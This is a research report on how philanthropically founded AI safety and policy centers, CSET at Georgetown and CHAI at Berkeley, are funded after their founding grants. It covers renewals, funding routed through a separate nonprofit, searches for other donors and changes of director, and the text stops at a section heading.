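# After the founding grant: renewal, endowment and funder exit at philanthropically founded AI centers

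## What is a founding grant, and what can follow it?

A founding grant is the first large gift to a research center, and it allows the center to open. It normally runs for a fixed number of years, often five. Several centers that work on AI safety (preventing serious harm from AI systems) or AI policy began with a single founding grant from one donor. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker in San Francisco, recommended $5,555,550 over five years for the computer scientist Stuart Russell to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. In January 2019 a grant of $55 million over five years launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, according to Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

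Donors have started organizations in other fields too. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) mentions the Center for Global Development, which the donor Ed Scott helped to start. In *Funder-Initiated Startups*, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky wrote that he and his colleagues had come across many such cases, which surprised them because people who can work on an organization full-time would seem best placed to start it. The obvious weakness of this arrangement is that the center depends on one donor from its first day. When Open Philanthropy decided on the CHAI grant, it knew of nobody else likely to give the center substantial money soon.

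### Why the grant has an end date

A new center needs a commitment of several years because it has to hire people before it has a track record. Open Philanthropy expected long-term support to make Russell's recruiting easier, and it cited the long commitment a new center requires as one reason for the size of the CSET grant.

Funders stop at five years mostly because they have doubts. Open Philanthropy gave only a 50 percent chance that CHAI, two years on, would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisors. With CSET, Open Philanthropy worried that it might be too early to give useful advice on such an uncertain technology. It also relied heavily on the center's first director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, and would need to reconsider its support if he left.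 An end date lets a funder with doubts like these reassess the center without having to cancel anything, and does not mean that the funder intends to leave.

In some newer founding grants, part of the money depends on what happens during the grant term. Resolution, an AI alignment research organization (alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), received a $160 million grant in 2026. Of that, $108 million is a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

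### Five things that can follow

Bridgespan's *How do I decide whether or not to continue funding?* (2016) gives a funder three choices at the end of a term: renew, leave with some transitional support, or leave without it. More outcomes are possible for a center, because other donors also influence what happens to it.

A renewal is a later grant from the same funder that continues or enlarges its support. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* labels CHAI's second grant, made in 2021, a renewal. A renewal can be much larger than the support that preceded it. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, received a three-year, $68 million renewal, more than double its support from the same funder over the previous four years, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

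Replacement means that other funders take over all or part of the cost. Resolution has one funder for now and plans to raise larger sums from several sources once it has results to show.

An endowment is a fund that the center or its university invests and keeps, spending only a small share each year. That share, called the payout rate, is commonly 4 to 5 percent, so the fund must be 20 to 25 times the yearly income it provides.

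A planned exit usually comes with a tie-off grant, a last grant that gives the grantee time to adjust before the funder leaves. It is often smaller than the grants before it. The Ford Foundation's *Tie Off* grant to Tufts University, for a center that studies young people's civic participation, was $200,000 for the year from September 2024. The Kauffman Foundation's similar *Sunset Grants* offered a single grant of up to $100,000 to grantees that no longer fitted its priorities, and made recipients ineligible for further money until 2027. Exits can also take longer. In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, a 2023 article in Inside Philanthropy, Julia Stasch, a former president of the MacArthur Foundation, described tie-off grants over several years for groups with a long relationship to the foundation. She said the foundation would simply end its support where the loss would not cause "catastrophic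 disruption".

The last possibility is closure. A center may close after its funder leaves and nobody replaces it, though it can also close for reasons other than money. One outcome can also lead to another. A renewal may give a center time to find other donors, and a tie-off grant may be followed by replacement or closure.

### Who decides

Most of this money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Their foundation is called Good Ventures. Tuna explained in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that instead of hiring their own foundation staff, the couple worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to create the separate project that became Open Philanthropy. For most of its history Open Philanthropy worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", in the words of Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

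Announcements describe grants as "recommended" by Open Philanthropy because its staff investigate a center and propose an amount, and a separate legal entity awards the money. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists several such entities, including donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor recommends gifts), a public charity and the Good Ventures Foundation. The staff's judgment mostly decides whether a single grant is made. Coefficient Giving reported that by 2026 a typical grant in its AI and biosecurity portfolio needed active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

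The donors decide which fields to support and how fast to spend. Both sit on the boards of the two organizations that employ most of the staff, and Tuna chairs both boards. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving, and stated that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. It said that its leaders had too little time and energy for so many strategies, and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Otis Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributed faster giving primarily to the couple's own wish to spend sooner. Good research therefore secures only the staff's approval of a center's work, and the center also needs the donors to favor its field.

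Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, and all its program areas became funds that other donors can join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It had already directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024, including through a shared fund against lead poisoning. Good Ventures remained by far the largest source. By Coefficient Giving's count, it directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors.

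The change only partly helps a center that hopes to replace its founding donor. Ben Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, expected Coefficient Giving to be one of two main channels for new wealth from the planned stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. Donors who give through its funds would bring new money, but the same staff would choose the grants, so a center those staff had turned down would gain little.

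Tuna and Moskovitz also plan to spend down their wealth, giving away nearly all of it within their lifetimes instead of leaving a permanent foundation. This plan allows Good Ventures to pay out large sums now, but it also means that no center can count on Good Ventures' funding forever.

### How the money reaches a university center

A center inside a university usually cannot sign a grant agreement or employ anyone in its own name, so its host university does both. Open Philanthropy therefore recommended that the CSET grant go to Georgetown and the CHAI grant to UC Berkeley. The terms of such a grant require the university to spend the money on the center.

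The university may, however, keep part of the grant as overhead, or indirect costs, to pay for general administration that serves the whole institution. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overhead to 10 percent of direct costs. A $55 million grant can therefore include up to $5 million of overhead on $50 million of direct costs.

Universities often want more than this. Harvard FAS's *Indirect Costs* sets a minimum overhead rate of 15 percent on awards from foundations, under a pilot that began in November 2025. If a funder's ceiling is lower, the faculty accepts the money only if it can recover the difference another way, such as by charging professors' salaries to the grant. A low overhead rate may therefore save a center less than it appears to. In a statement that the University of California reproduces, the Ford Foundation acknowledged that its 10 percent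 rate on project grants did not cover the cost of administering a project, and announced a rise to 20 percent. Some universities charge less, or nothing, on money that they record as a gift rather than a sponsored award.

The remaining money pays mostly for university employees, who are subject to the university's hiring procedures and pay rules. Their salaries come out of particular accounts. According to Tufts University's *Award Closeout*, the office that manages awards sends a notice ninety days before an award ends, and the department files a pay change to move employees and students off the award. A center with one grant may have no other account to move them to.

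A funder can also pay for staff outside the university. Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a separate nonprofit, so that it could hire engineers for its work with CHAI.

A founding grant can last beyond its original end date because a center spends slowly while it is still hiring. Suppose a center has $10 million for five years, or $2 million a year, but spends $0.5 million in its first year, $1 million in its second, $1.5 million in its third and $2 million in each of the last two. It ends year five with $3 million, enough for another eighteen months. Centers usually use such a balance through a no-cost extension, which moves the end date without adding money. At Tufts, the lead researcher asks for one if the work is unfinished at the ninety-day notice. Renewals can stretch the money further when they arrive before the founding grant has run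 out, as those of CHAI and CSET did in 2021. A center may well spend a five-year grant over six or seven years, so the announced term is a poor guide to when it will run short.

### What the money may do

General support, such as the $8 million that Open Philanthropy recommended for CSET in January 2021, is money that a center may spend on any of its work. Project support is tied to one purpose. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* records $2,587,634 over three years to help Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's lab buy computing power. A center can win several project grants and still have no money to pay its director or operations staff, so its total income can make it look more secure than it is.

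There are also three ways to hold money for later years, and their costs differ greatly. The examples assume a center that spends $5 million a year and ignore inflation.

| Form | What the holder does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve | Keeps it unspent against a loss of income | $2.5 million covers six months |
| Term fund | Invests it and spends it to zero over a set number of years | About $39 million, earning 5 percent a year, covers ten years |
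| Endowment | Invests it, keeps the capital and spends a small share each year | $100 million, at a payout rate of 5 percent, covers every year |

A grant's purpose and end date still apply to any money left over from it unless the funder agrees to change them, so that money is not automatically a reserve. It does count toward a center's runway, which is how long the center can operate on the money it has and the income it is sure of. With $2.5 million in reserve and $10 million still to come under a signed grant, the center in the table has a runway of two and a half years. That figure does not include a renewal that the director expects but nobody has yet approved.

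## What followed CSET's founding grant?

Open Philanthropy recommended three more grants to CSET in 2021, before the founding grant had run out. These brought its total to about $105 million, and it does not appear to have announced another since. CSET began looking for other donors as the original five years ended. By 2025 its largest new gifts came from donors who had not helped found it.

### Four grants in three years

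| Date | Amount | Stated term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55,000,000 | Five years | Launching the center |
| January 2021 | $8,000,000 | None | General support |
| August 2021 | $38,920,000 | Three years | General support |
| August 2021 | $3,330,000 | Three years | A biosecurity project |

The $8 million came two years into the founding term. Open Philanthropy intended it to add to the original support, particularly for work on security and AI. It gave much the same purpose for the $38.92 million, which came 31 months into the 60-month term. If CSET had spent the founding grant evenly, it would have used about $28 million by then and had about $27 million left. It had probably spent less, because it began with two employees. CSET therefore did not need the new money to keep running, and could plan to employ more people and operate for longer while it still had more than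 two years of income ahead of it.

The biosecurity grant came from a different team at Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the three AI grants, while Andrew Snyder-Beattie investigated the fourth, for a study of dual-use research in the biosciences (research that could serve medicine or weapons). It appears under August 2021 in Good Ventures' *Grants Database*. A center that works in two fields can apply to two teams at the same grantmaker, which gives it some protection if one team loses interest, but not if the donors behind both teams do.

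When CSET announced the new money, it reported an increase of $42 million and a total of more than $100 million from 2019 to 2025. The two August grants add up to $42.25 million, which explains the increase. With the founding grant, they come to only $97.25 million, so the total probably also includes the $8 million from January. All four grants come to $105.25 million.

The number of years the funding covers is less clear. EA Forum's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates the notice to August 25, 2021, and gives its title, which has CSET spreading the $100 million over five years. The text of the notice gives the period as 2019 to 2025, which is seven calendar years. The average would be about $21 million a year over five years, or about $15 million over seven. Seven years is the safer reading because the text gives actual dates. On that reading, the 2021 grants raised CSET's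 average yearly income from this funder by about a third, from $11 million to $15 million, and carried the center roughly two years past its original end date.

More than 90% of the money added in 2021 was general support. Dewey Murdick, then CSET's director, called the center's model unique among think tanks because its funding let researchers pursue the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables". He said this while thanking his funders and didn't support it with a comparison to other think tanks. His remark is good evidence that CSET's staff believed they had this freedom, but weaker evidence that it changed what they wrote.

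Outsiders can't easily tell why Open Philanthropy enlarged its support so early. It published a long case for the founding grant, including a section on risks, but only a short paragraph for each grant in 2021. CSET called the new money a vote of confidence in its work and its policy outcomes. It pointed to more than 120 reports, citations by the White House and the National Security Commission on AI, and former staff now at the National Security Council and in Congress.

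These results fit two of the aims that Open Philanthropy had recorded in 2019: to write reports and briefings for policymakers, and to prepare people for important policy jobs. But they measure activity and reach, so they do not show whether the advice was good. Open Philanthropy had also worried at the start that a think tank of this kind might do harm by drawing regulators' attention to AI too soon, and these results do not show whether that happened.

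### The departure of the first director

Open Philanthropy relied on Jason Matheny partly because leaders in defense, intelligence and policy, in private conversations, had described him as credible and well informed. Its staff also believed that he combined government experience with unusual attention to the risks of new technology, and that he shared their interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. Open Philanthropy had warned that if he left, it would need to "reconsider our support for, and alignment with, the future plans for CSET".

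Jordan Schneider, who runs a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, theorized in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that the center exists only because of Matheny. Schneider argued that funders at the time paid little attention to China's progress in AI, and that it took someone they already trusted to persuade them.

Matheny was still running CSET when Open Philanthropy recommended the $8 million in January 2021, but he left for a White House post later that year. Murdick was director by the time CSET announced the largest renewal in August. Open Philanthropy committed another $42 million within months of losing the person it had relied on most.

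Open Philanthropy had warned that it would reconsider, not that it would withdraw, and it may well have reconsidered and been satisfied. It already knew Murdick, who had been CSET's first director of data science and had worked at the same intelligence research agency as Matheny. In 2019 it had listed him among the founding team whose qualifications impressed it. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, was still director of strategy. Matheny's new job was also close to what Open Philanthropy had hoped for when it made training future policymakers one of CSET's aims.

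It is also possible that the two sides had agreed on most of the renewal before Matheny left. The award dates do not show when the talks began, and Open Philanthropy's short paragraph on the August grant does not mention the change of director.

CSET had a strong early record and an obvious successor on its staff, so its experience is not enough to conclude that directors matter little to a founding donor. A center whose founder left after a weak start, with nobody ready to take over, would be a much harder test of the same kind of warning.

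### Staff and spending

CSET grew quickly, and most of its growth came in its first three years.

| Date | Full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Start | 2 |
| 2019 | About 30 |
| August 2021 | More than 50 |
| Third anniversary | 53 |
| 2023 | 63 |
| Late 2025 | About 50 |

The figures for 2019 and late 2025 come from a conversation between Toner and the host of a podcast by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, so they are rougher than the others, which come from CSET itself. In a published letter to CSET's supporters, Murdick described 2022 as a year of organizational growth, and the number of full-time staff reached its highest known level in 2023. CSET (2023) also counted 41 new colleagues that year, but only 10 of them were full-time employees, and 23 were student assistants.

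Between 2023 and late 2025, the full-time staff fell by about a fifth. Toner presented the current size as a choice, saying that CSET was roughly happy with around 50 people and that a cohesive culture, in which people work across teams, is hard to keep much above that size. The fall also came while the center had no announced renewal and was trying to replace a very large donor. Funding pressure is therefore also a plausible explanation, though CSET does not appear to have connected the fall with its funding.

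Staff numbers also help in estimating how long the money could last. Divided among 50 to 63 full-time employees, an income of $15 million a year is about $240,000 to $300,000 each. That has to cover salaries, benefits, Georgetown's overhead, data and translation, and possibly CSET's own grants to outside researchers, a program that Toner ran and CSET described as a multimillion-dollar operation. So $15 million is probably close to the center's annual cost at full size. The center would have cost less in 2019 and 2020, when it had fewer people, and the unspent money would have carried over to later years.

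### The search for other donors

Just as the founding term was ending, Murdick wrote in his letter for the 2023 annual report that in 2024 CSET would be "diversifying our funding and research". The report's list of donors, which covers all gifts since the founding, shows why. Open Philanthropy is the only donor in the top group, at more than $100 million. The next group consists of the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation, each at between $1 million and $6 million.

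CSET publishes donations as ranges instead of exact amounts. For the donors other than Open Philanthropy on the 2023 list, the low ends of those ranges add up to about $5 million and the high ends to about $22 million. Open Philanthropy therefore supplied between 82 and 96 percent of the money that CSET had raised or secured in its first five years.

Grants from other foundations were much smaller and usually shorter. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a grant of $300,000 to CSET over 24 months from December 2023. In October 2024, Hewlett gave another $275,000 over 12 months. CSET would need about 55 grants of that size every year to replace $15 million. Hewlett has nonetheless been a steady supporter. CSET was already thanking it in 2021, and its grants totaled at least $1 million by 2023.

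Some of the new money was for a narrower purpose. The Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $250,000 grant for meetings and research on how the federal government might use generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), from November 2023 to February 2025. Unlike Open Philanthropy's general support, such a grant cannot sustain a data team or a translation service for others to use.

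A year later the list was longer, but little richer. In his letter for CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), Murdick wrote that the center had widened its network beyond federal officials to include more industry leaders and philanthropists. Seven donors were new:

- the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies
- the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative
- Google Research
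- Microsoft
- the National Science Foundation
- Schmidt Sciences
- Domino Data Lab, a software company

Based on their giving ranges, the seven donors had given a combined $280,000 to $1.5 million, approximately. Even the higher total would pay for little more than a month at $15 million a year. An existing donor, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, had moved up to the group that had given $1 million or more, which was the most encouraging sign for CSET.

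CSET also lowered the top category on its donor list from "$100 million or more" to "$10 million or more." Open Philanthropy was still the only donor in that category, but readers can no longer see how much more it has given than the other donors, or whether its total has risen.

Unlike the earlier lists, the one in CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) covers only gifts made that year, so it gives a first view of the center's current funders.

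| List | Gifts covered | Open Philanthropy | Next or largest other donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | All since founding | $100 million or more | Musk, NobleReach and Hewlett foundations |
| 2024 | All since founding | $10 million or more | The same three, and the McGovern Foundation |
| 2025 | Made in 2025 | Absent | Craig Falls and Google.org |

The individual donor Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm, Google.org, each gave at least $1 million. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and the NobleReach, Smith Richardson and Hewlett foundations each gave between $100,000 and $999,999. Companies such as Apple and the defense contractor Leidos gave less. One of the smallest gifts came from Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. Open Philanthropy had drawn on his report about the dangers of seeking technological superiority in its 2019 case for CSET.

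The 2025 gifts add up to at least $2.4 million, about two months of spending at the earlier average. The true total could be several times higher, because the top range has no upper limit. The cumulative list in CSET's *Funding Policy* puts both Falls and Google.org below $10 million, so together they could have given almost $20 million. This range is too wide to tell whether CSET has replaced its founding donor or only begun to.

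CSET's annual and cumulative funding lists also seem inconsistent. CSET listed Forterra, which makes self-driving military vehicles, at between $15,000 and $99,999 for 2025 alone, but below $15,000 in the cumulative list. The company Scale AI is in the cumulative list but in none of the three annual ones.

### Has Open Philanthropy left?

Open Philanthropy is absent from the 2025 list, which could look like an exit. Its last known grants to CSET date from 2021, and two of them had three-year terms. There appears to be no public record of a later grant under either that name or its new one, Coefficient Giving.

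But the 2025 list shows gifts made that year, not money spent. CSET had said in 2021 that its funding would run until 2025, and if it spent slowly in its early years, it could have had some left even after that. Similarly, the National Science Foundation supported a CSET workshop in July 2025 but is absent from that year's list, probably because it had made the award earlier. The 2024 report already listed it as a donor.

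Toner's account also counts against an early exit. In the 80,000 Hours interview, released in November 2025, she said in the present tense that CSET had "a large amount of funding from Open Philanthropy". She was answering a question about whether funders influence the center's research, so she had no particular reason to play up the relationship. Open Philanthropy is still at the top of the cumulative list in a copy from September 2026, but this is weak evidence because a past donor would stay there whether or not it gave again.

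There also appears to be no public statement of an exit and no tie-off grant. On this evidence, the funder may have left, may be waiting for its earlier money to run out, or may have made a new grant without announcing it yet. CSET's next yearly list of gifts should help show which. CSET published the last one on March 31, 2026, so the list for 2026 may come out in the spring of 2027.

### New income and a new director

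CSET has also started to sell memberships in CSET Forum, a program for companies, foundations and individuals interested in security and technology. Members at every level get early access to reports, invitations to roundtables with researchers and a place at an annual lunch. Members at the top level can also request three private briefings, and those at the next level can request two. CSET expects the program to provide resources it needs to continue its work, but it does not publish the fees, so outsiders cannot estimate the program's income.

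The center can probably spend membership fees as it likes, which is an advantage over project grants. But researchers who brief members have less time for other work, and the fees bring the center closer to companies with a direct interest in its findings. Nvidia, the chip designer, gave CSET between $1,000 and $14,999 in 2025, while CSET's researchers were writing about controls on the export of chips to China. A gift of that size gives Nvidia little power over a center that costs millions of dollars a year. A gift of $1 million or more from Google.org gives the donor more power, because CSET would notice its loss.

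Toner said that industry money was a very small part of the budget and that the center kept it separate, which would make it very hard for a company to influence any findings. She said CSET took similar care with philanthropic donors, including Open Philanthropy. Employees must also tell their managers about outside interests that overlap with their work, and CSET reviews these disclosures twice a year. Such rules deal mainly with individual staff members' conflicts of interest. They offer less protection against the risk that a center gradually comes to avoid certain topics for fear of losing a donor. That risk was arguably greater when one donor supplied more than four-fifths of the money, although that donor did not sell chips.

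In October 2025 CSET launched a six-member advisory board. Its members include Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department; Michael Brown, a venture investor who once led the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit; and Joel Meyer, who leads work with civilian federal agencies at the AI company Anthropic. Judging by their CSET biographies, none of the six currently works for a grantmaking foundation. Their contacts are mostly in government, defense, investment and technology, where CSET has been looking for new supporters, but CSET has not described the board as a way to raise money.

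The board arrived a month after another change of director. Toner took over from Murdick as interim executive director on September 2, 2025, and CSET gave no reason for his departure. She and a new director of analysis, Cara LaPointe, used the change to carry out a strategic review. It led to four priorities for 2026:

- analysis of the American and Chinese technology sectors
- responsible use of AI in national security
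- Project ATLAS, a tool that draws on large collections of scientific papers to find emerging areas of research
- more work on the security and governance of the most advanced AI systems

Toner also took over in a more crowded field. She told ChinaTalk that larger think tanks had adopted parts of CSET's approach, such as its translations and data visualizations. She welcomed this as proof that the model worked, but said that CSET now had competition and had to show where it provided particular value. It has to show donors the same thing, because those who care about AI and national security now have several organizations to choose from, up from only a few in 2019.

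CSET still described Toner as interim executive director when she testified before a Senate committee on April 22, 2026. By August, its staff page listed her as Executive Director, so her appointment had become permanent. Murdick's appointment as director and a $42 million grant from Open Philanthropy came within months of each other in 2021. Toner once worked for Open Philanthropy and is probably well known there, but no comparable grant has become public since she took over.

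## What followed CHAI's founding grant?

Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CHAI in January 2021 for another five years, at roughly twice the yearly rate. That term has now ended, and there appears to be no public record of a second renewal or a new main donor. But CHAI has tended to spend less than it planned, so it may still be using the money from 2021.

### The plan for $7 million a year

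In 2016 Stuart Russell estimated that with full funding the center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The founding grant averaged $1.1 million a year, less than his low estimate for the first year.

Russell had other money for his own research and his students. Open Philanthropy listed about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. It understood that Russell had already committed most of this, or soon would, and that he would not announce a center without substantial new funding. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, or at most $1 million a year. Open Philanthropy chose not to wait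 for the decision, which was months away and uncertain because competition was strong.

Nobody had promised the money for a center of the size Russell described, but Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant did not depend on that size. It hoped that a center at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of machine learning research and easier for researchers to discuss and learn about. It had also been studying how donors build new academic fields, and it had the impression that successful efforts very commonly included new centers.

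### Did the 2016 forecast come true?

According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, the grantmaker began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, so its forecast for CHAI was among the earliest. It gave a 50 percent chance that, by August 2018, CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a good reputation. Since the forecast required both, Open Philanthropy must have thought each was at least 50 percent likely.

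Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the result of this forecast. According to Prieto's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022), staff typically score their forecasts while investigating a renewal, so somebody probably scored this one before January 2021. But Prieto reported only organization-wide totals. Staff had made 2,850 forecasts by March 2022 and had marked 743 of them true or false. He also warned that the person who scored a forecast was usually the person who had made it.

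CHAI spent about $2 million in 2019, right at the threshold in the spending condition. But the deadline was 2018, and there seems to be no public spending figure for that year.

The evidence on CHAI's reputation is favorable but not independent of Open Philanthropy. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended CHAI to donors in *Center for Human-Compatible AI*. It praised the faculty's reputation and mentioned three papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. However, Founders Pledge relied on the expertise of current and former Open Philanthropy staff and disclosed that it had received several unrelated grants from Open Philanthropy.

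CHAI had therefore probably met both conditions by the time of the renewal, though perhaps not by August 2018. Knowing whether it had met them by August would help little in judging Open Philanthropy's skill at forecasting. Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

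### The renewal

Open Philanthropy lists the renewal at $11,955,246 over five years, to let CHAI expand its research and student training. The renewal averages about $2.4 million a year, a little over a third of the $7 million in Russell's plan. The founding grant averaged about a sixth of that $7 million per year.

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures both noted that they updated the amount of the 2021 renewal in April 2024, but neither gave a reason. The EA Forum's article *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* puts Open Philanthropy's total support at just over $17.1 million as of June 2022. Subtracting the founding grant and a $200,000 supplement from 2019 leaves roughly $11.4 million as the original amount of the renewal. On that estimate, the update added $500,000 to $600,000, or about 5 percent. That might cover higher costs or one extra project, but it would not keep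 the center running much longer.

CHAI's renewal came 53 months into a 60-month term, whereas CSET's largest renewal came after 31 months. But CHAI still had about $3.9 million in cash and pledges at the end of 2020, enough for 1.8 years at its planned rate of spending.

### What CHAI spent

| Year | Planned | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About $3 million | $2 million |
| 2020 | About $2.1 million | $1.65 million |
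| 2021 | $2.2 million | $1.25 million |
| 2022 | $1.75 million | No public figure |

CHAI spent far less than $7 million in these years, and less than even its much smaller plans called for. The pandemic explains much of the shortfall in 2020 and 2021, but not the one in 2019. Slow hiring may have contributed. In 2017, AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* raised the possibility that slow hiring at new centers, including CHAI, would hold down spending.

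A shortage of cash therefore probably did not keep CHAI small from one year to the next. Its funding may still have limited how far ahead it could plan. A doctorate often takes five years or more, so a center with less than two years of money takes a risk when it promises to support new students until they finish.

The renewal greatly reduced that risk. At the end of 2021 CHAI had about $11 million in cash and pledges, enough for about six years at its planned 2022 spending. That is about $3 million less than the previous year's balance plus the renewal, minus the year's spending. University overhead could account for about $1 million of the difference, but the rest has no public explanation, so any estimate of how long CHAI's money would last is rough.

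CHAI also involved more people than its budget suggests. In a message that Founders Pledge published around 2020 or 2021, CHAI's leaders counted 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers, and 5 staff. Divided among the roughly 35 graduate researchers, postdocs and staff, the $1.65 million that CHAI spent in 2020 would have come to about $47,000 each, including benefits and any tuition. Other grants, fellowships or teaching jobs probably paid for many of them.

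### Grants through a separate nonprofit

Some of Open Philanthropy's money reached CHAI through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which had close ties to CHAI from the start. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, helped launch both organizations and became CHAI's first research scientist in 2018, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*.

| Date | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
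|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | UC Berkeley | Launching CHAI, over five years |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | BERI | Engineers |
| November 2019 | $200,000 | UC Berkeley | Graduate students and postdocs, over two years |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | BERI | Machine learning researchers for one year, and support for CHAI for two |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | UC Berkeley | Renewal, over five years |
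| February 2022 | $1,126,160 | BERI | A computer cluster |
| After February 2022 | $1,050,000 | BERI | Internships, over two years |

These grants total $20.8 million, of which $3.1 million, or 15 percent, went to BERI. Including an earlier grant to BERI, from July 2017, would raise both dollar amounts.

The two grants in November 2019 added $905,000 while the founding grant still had almost two years to run. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* describes the smaller one as a supplement to the founding grant. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Collaboration (2019)*, an entry in an online database about AI safety, dates the larger one to that month. With that grant, Open Philanthropy paid for machine learning researchers hired by BERI, not the university.

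Open Philanthropy expected BERI to use the cluster grant to arrange the cluster's construction, buy computing resources and hire a part-time system administrator. The date in the table is inferred. In its later internship grant, Open Philanthropy referred to support from February 2022, which is almost certainly this grant.

Open Philanthropy first listed the internship grant at $500,000, for research stipends, software and computing. It updated the amount in May 2025, and Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* gives the new figure as $1,050,000. CHAI usually hosted about seven interns a year around 2020. At that rate, the larger grant would provide $75,000 for each intern, so CHAI had probably enlarged the program or given its interns much more computing power.

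Open Philanthropy gave no reason for using BERI, but the funding's purposes suggest it may have wanted to avoid university hiring and purchasing rules. Those rules are a poor fit for a one-year engineering job, a part-time administrator or a quick order of computer hardware. They also suit some of CHAI's interns poorly, because these were people in technical jobs who wanted to move into AI safety rather than students. A small nonprofit can hire and pay such people under its own rules. The funder can also try something for a year or two without adding it to the center's permanent costs.

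The arrangement has drawbacks. Researchers BERI hires on one year's funding have less job security than one might expect from the center's five-year grant. CHAI's finances are also harder to follow, because money BERI spends on CHAI's behalf may not appear in CHAI's own figures. The cluster grant alone equaled about 90 percent of what CHAI spent in 2021.

### After the renewal

The renewal's five years ended in January 2026 if they began with the award, or in August 2026 if they began when the founding term ended. With a no-cost extension, the money may have lasted longer. $11 million would last from the end of 2021 until early 2028 at $1.75 million a year, or until the end of 2026 at $2.2 million a year. CHAI does not appear to have published its spending since 2021, so outsiders cannot tell which estimate is closer.

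Other known donors gave far too little to take over CHAI's funding. By June 2022 CHAI had received nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of AI safety work, and over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which pool gifts from many donors. Together they had given about $150,000 a year since the founding, or about a twelfth of CHAI's running costs. The Leverhulme money was also due to end around 2026, if its ten years began near the center's launch.

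Open Philanthropy was still funding CHAI in May 2025, when it increased the internship grant. It had also added money to CHAI in 2024, again by increasing existing funding rather than making a new grant. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, could extend the 2021 renewal in the same way, so a search for new grants could miss continued support.

Coefficient Giving could also support CHAI's professors without supporting the center. Open Philanthropy had already recommended a $775,000 gift to the InterACT Lab at Berkeley, led by Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's original investigators. A professor with direct funding can continue the same research whether or not CHAI has a grant.

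I found no good public count of CHAI's present size, and other signs of its condition are weak. The first item on CHAI's news page, in a copy Longterm Wiki took in March 2026, is a research item from March 2025. The center may have become less active, or nobody may have updated the page. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology news site, described Russell in October 2026 as a Berkeley professor and co-founder of CHAI, but he would be a co-founder even if the center had closed.

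If no new money has come, CHAI is more likely to shrink than to disappear, because its investigators are professors with posts at Berkeley and other universities. CSET, by contrast, has about 50 full-time employees to pay. CHAI's small staff, internships, support for students and annual workshop are most at risk because they depend on the center itself. The workshop cost about $1,000 per person in 2019, when 85 people attended.

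## What do funders say in advance about renewing and leaving?

Open Philanthropy gave CSET and CHAI grants with set terms, and decided on further funding after seeing how each center was doing. Other funders set an end date for their support at the start, or announce one before the last grant runs out. An end date helps a center plan, while waiting to decide leaves the funder free to judge the center's progress. How useful either practice is to a center depends on how long the terms are and whether the funder keeps to its plans.

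### How Open Philanthropy decides on a renewal

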